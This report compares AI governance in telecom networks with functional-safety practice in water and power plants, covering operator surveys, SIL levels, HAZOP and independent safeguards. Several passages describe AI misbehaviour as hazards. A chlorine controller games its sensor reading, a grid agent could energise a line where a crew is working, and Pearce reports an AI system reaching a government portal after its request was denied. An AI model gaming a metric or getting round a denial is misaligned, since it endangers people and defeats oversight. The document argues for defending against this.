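TM Forum and IBM's Institute for Business Value surveyed 130 leaders at operators worldwide, according to TM Forum's *Trust and assurance the key to scaling AI deployments*. The results suggest that many operators could not yet prove to a regulator that their AI is safe. TM Forum's *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* reports that 72% of respondents were confident that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% of all operators could produce evidence that outsiders could review.

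Of the 130 respondents, 14% is about 18 people. If the respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 8% to 20%, so even at the high end, four out of five operators would lack such evidence.

Developing Telecoms' *TM Forum* (2026) reports slightly different figures, taken from a speech by TM Forum's chief executive, Nik Willetts. He said 72% of "enterprises" trusted their AI agents and 18% could support that trust with evidence ready for regulators. The 18% may be a share of only those that trusted their agents, since 18% of 72% is 13%, close to TM Forum's figure of 14% of all operators.

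The survey did not show that operators were deploying AI faster than they could govern it, although TM Forum had expected this. Operators appear to lack evidence rather than internal rules. An operator may have a sensible approval process and still be unable to show an outsider which version of a model made a decision.

Closing this gap will take money. TM Forum found that 43% of operators were already investing in governance, audit and assurance for "sovereign" AI, according to IoT Insider. Sovereign AI gives countries and customers more control over their data and systems. Most operators still have some time before they hand over more decisions. In NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, 88% of organisations placed themselves at autonomy levels 1 to 3. NVIDIA sells AI hardware to operators, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

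### How industrial plants handle the same risks

Power grids and water plants use operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint guidance on adding AI to these systems, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

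In its guidance, CISA warns that models can drift over time and that safety processes can be bypassed, two risks familiar from telecom. A model of a water plant can drift because a pump wears out, even if nobody retrains the model. The guidance is voluntary, so it has no more legal force than telecom standards, but it pays more attention to physical safety.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. NIST adapts the framework to particular uses through "profiles", and a profile for critical infrastructure can set out which risks operators should examine. But each organisation decides how much risk it will accept, so two water companies could follow the framework and choose very different limits.

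Functional-safety standards are much more specific. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the approach to process plants, such as chemical works. Engineers first identify what could go wrong and how often. They then decide how much protection each hazard needs and give the protection a safety integrity level (SIL). For protection that a plant needs no more than once a year, the levels are:

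| Level | Chance that the protection fails when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose an AI controller adjusts the chlorine in drinking water and would cause a dangerous overdose once in ten years without protection. The water company decides to tolerate one overdose in 2,000 years. The greatest acceptable chance of failure is:

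tolerable frequency ÷ frequency without protection = (1/2,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/200

The company therefore needs SIL 2 protection, such as a separate sensor that closes a valve. This protection has to be independent enough to work when the controller fails. Under IEC 61511, the company can also claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from protection provided by its ordinary control system if that system doesn't meet the standard's safety requirements. The company would therefore still need the valve even if the AI controller performed perfectly for years.

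At SIL 2 or above, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 recommends neither AI for fault correction nor software that reconfigures itself during operation. A plant could still use a learning controller for routine work, with simple fixed protection around it.

### What a power grid or water plant could borrow

Telecom's practice of rating autonomy by task would transfer well. A water company could let software schedule its pumps without giving it control of the chlorine. An autonomy level alone would not show why this matters, so the company should record the worst plausible mistake beside it:

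| Task | Autonomy level | Worst plausible mistake | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run pumps when electricity is cheap | 4 | Low pressure for an hour | Alarm and manual restart |
| Adjust the chlorine dose | 4 | Poisoned customers | Independent SIL 2 cut-off |

Giving a system a goal and letting it choose the method is riskier in a physical plant than in a telecom network. If a grid company asks an agent to restore power to a district as quickly as possible, the fastest method could be to energise a line that a repair crew is working on. Telecom intents leave the choice of method to the system, and the targets in TS 28.312 are not hard limits. A grid would need physical locks and work permits that the agent cannot override, however urgent its goal.

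An intent can also reward the wrong result in a water plant. If the goal is a safe chlorine reading, the controller could add chlorine just upstream of the sensor whenever the sensor takes a measurement. The readings would look safe while the rest of the water received too little chlorine. Random samples from customers' taps would reveal this, just as test phones can reveal that a network is refusing slow sessions.

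Declared scopes would help grid companies see where loops overlap, but one switch can affect equipment far away. Suppose three identical parallel lines carry 300 megawatts each and can safely carry 400. If a loop switches off one line for maintenance, the other two have to carry 450 megawatts each and are overloaded, although the loop controlled only the first line. Grid engineers can calculate such flows in advance, so they could base the loop's impact scope on that calculation instead of its supplier's estimate.

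A coordinator for conflicting control loops could be useful where their goals can be traded off against each other. A water company, for example, might use one to balance pumping costs against the freshness of the water in its tanks. No saving on treatment justifies exceeding the safe limit for a toxic substance, so the coordinator should remove every unsafe option before it compares the rest.

It also has to intervene before a negative outcome occurs, whereas TS 28.567 allows waiting for one. Waiting could mean a few minutes of slow service if the conflict is over radio settings, but if two loops control a pump and a valve, the first clear sign of a conflict could be a burst pipe. Grid companies already prevent some conflicts by giving voltage regulators along the same route different delays, so that one finishes before the next responds.

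Rollback is less useful for all these tasks than for mobile networks. A mobile operator can often restore an earlier antenna tilt in minutes, but a water company cannot recall water that people have drunk, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. Operators of physical plants therefore need to do more of their checks before acting, and staged rollout is safe only if the first stage cannot cause serious harm.

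The EU does not always classify grid AI by its physical consequences. The European Commission acknowledges that faulty forecasts of grid imbalances could affect stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it treats the forecasting system as outside the high-risk category because the link to harm is indirect. A grid company that relied only on the legal category could miss a system that deserves careful testing.

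### What telecom could borrow in return

Telecom standards generally start with a network's goals, the scopes of its loops and the conflicts between them. A hazard analysis would start with the harm. Process engineers often use a method called HAZOP, in which they apply words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each part of a system. Here is how it could work for an instruction to put a cell to sleep until morning:

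| Guide word | What could happen | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | The command to wake the cell never arrives | Commuters have no service |
| More | The same command also puts neighbouring cells to sleep | A town loses coverage |
| Late | The cell goes to sleep after a concert has ended | Crowds cannot connect |
| Other than | The wrong cell goes to sleep | An area loses emergency coverage |

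The "more" case is an example of action-space drift, so repeating the analysis after a software update could reveal that a familiar command now does more damage. Specification gaming is harder to find this way because every command can work as intended. Engineers would also need to ask, for each target, how the system could reach it while making somebody's service worse.

Operators could then set risk targets for the few functions where failure could kill people. TS 28.100 V17.1.0, which binds suppliers that claim conformance, does not include the severity or frequency of harm among its dimensions for evaluating autonomy (clause 4.3). Sharma's guardrail score does consider the service affected and how reversible an action is, but its points are not probabilities, so an operator cannot tell from a score of 13 how often people will lose emergency coverage.

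Suppose an energy-saving model proposes switching off the last emergency cell once every two years, and the operator will tolerate an actual switch-off once in 100 years. The safeguard may then miss at most one proposal in 50, which puts it in the SIL 1 range. If retraining makes the model propose the switch-off every month, the same safeguard would let one through about every four years. The operator would also have to rate the safeguard again, because the table above applies only to protection needed no more than once a year. A risk target would therefore give the operator a reason to reassess the system after it learns.

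The safeguard should be independent of the model and its maintainers. An operator could run the emergency-coverage rule on a separate computer with its own coverage map, and block the rApp and its coordination software from changing the rule or the map. If the model and the safeguard relied on the same faulty map, the model could wrongly propose switching off cell 12 and the safeguard could approve it.

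The safeguard's independence matters more as agents become better at finding other ways to complete a task. Pearce reports that an AI system accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request was denied. In a telecom network, the safeguard should therefore sit between the loop and the base station, where it can block a command that the coordination entity has refused.

The industrial approach has drawbacks. Engineers cannot analyse every possible change in a network with thousands of cells, and a safeguard that intervenes too often will waste energy or capacity. Many plants also have a clear safe state, such as a closed valve, whereas shutting down a telecom network would cut off emergency calls. These are good reasons to limit the full method to functions such as emergency coverage and the core network. For ordinary antenna settings, range checks and rollback will usually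 be enough.

The draft EU guidelines give operators another reason to keep protection separate. When deciding whether an AI system is a safety component, the European Commission considers whether a backup could prevent the harm. For example, AI that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline falls outside the high-risk category because independent safety systems keep operating. Separate protection could therefore make a network safer and reduce the legal duties that apply to the model it restrains.

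Incident reports could help operators learn from one another's failures, but the reporting rules need to account for autonomy. The US Federal Communications Commission has long required mobile operators to report outages that last at least 30 minutes and affect enough users. A network that repairs itself quickly could have 50 outages of 20 minutes each, almost 17 hours in total, without having to report any of them.

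NIS2 asks for the likely root cause of a significant incident, but its reporting thresholds do not depend on the network's autonomy level. The AI Act has a separate duty to report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but this applies only to high-risk AI. A more useful telecom report would include:

- the loop or agent that acted, with its model version and tools
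- its autonomy level for that task
- whether a person approved the action
- whether a safeguard intervened or failed
- how many people lost service, including access to emergency calls

Operators should also count how often a safeguard prevents harm. Suppose a safeguard stopped the energy-saving model from switching off an emergency cell twice in January and 20 times in June. No customer would have noticed, but the operator should find out what changed before the safeguard fails to prevent a shutdown.
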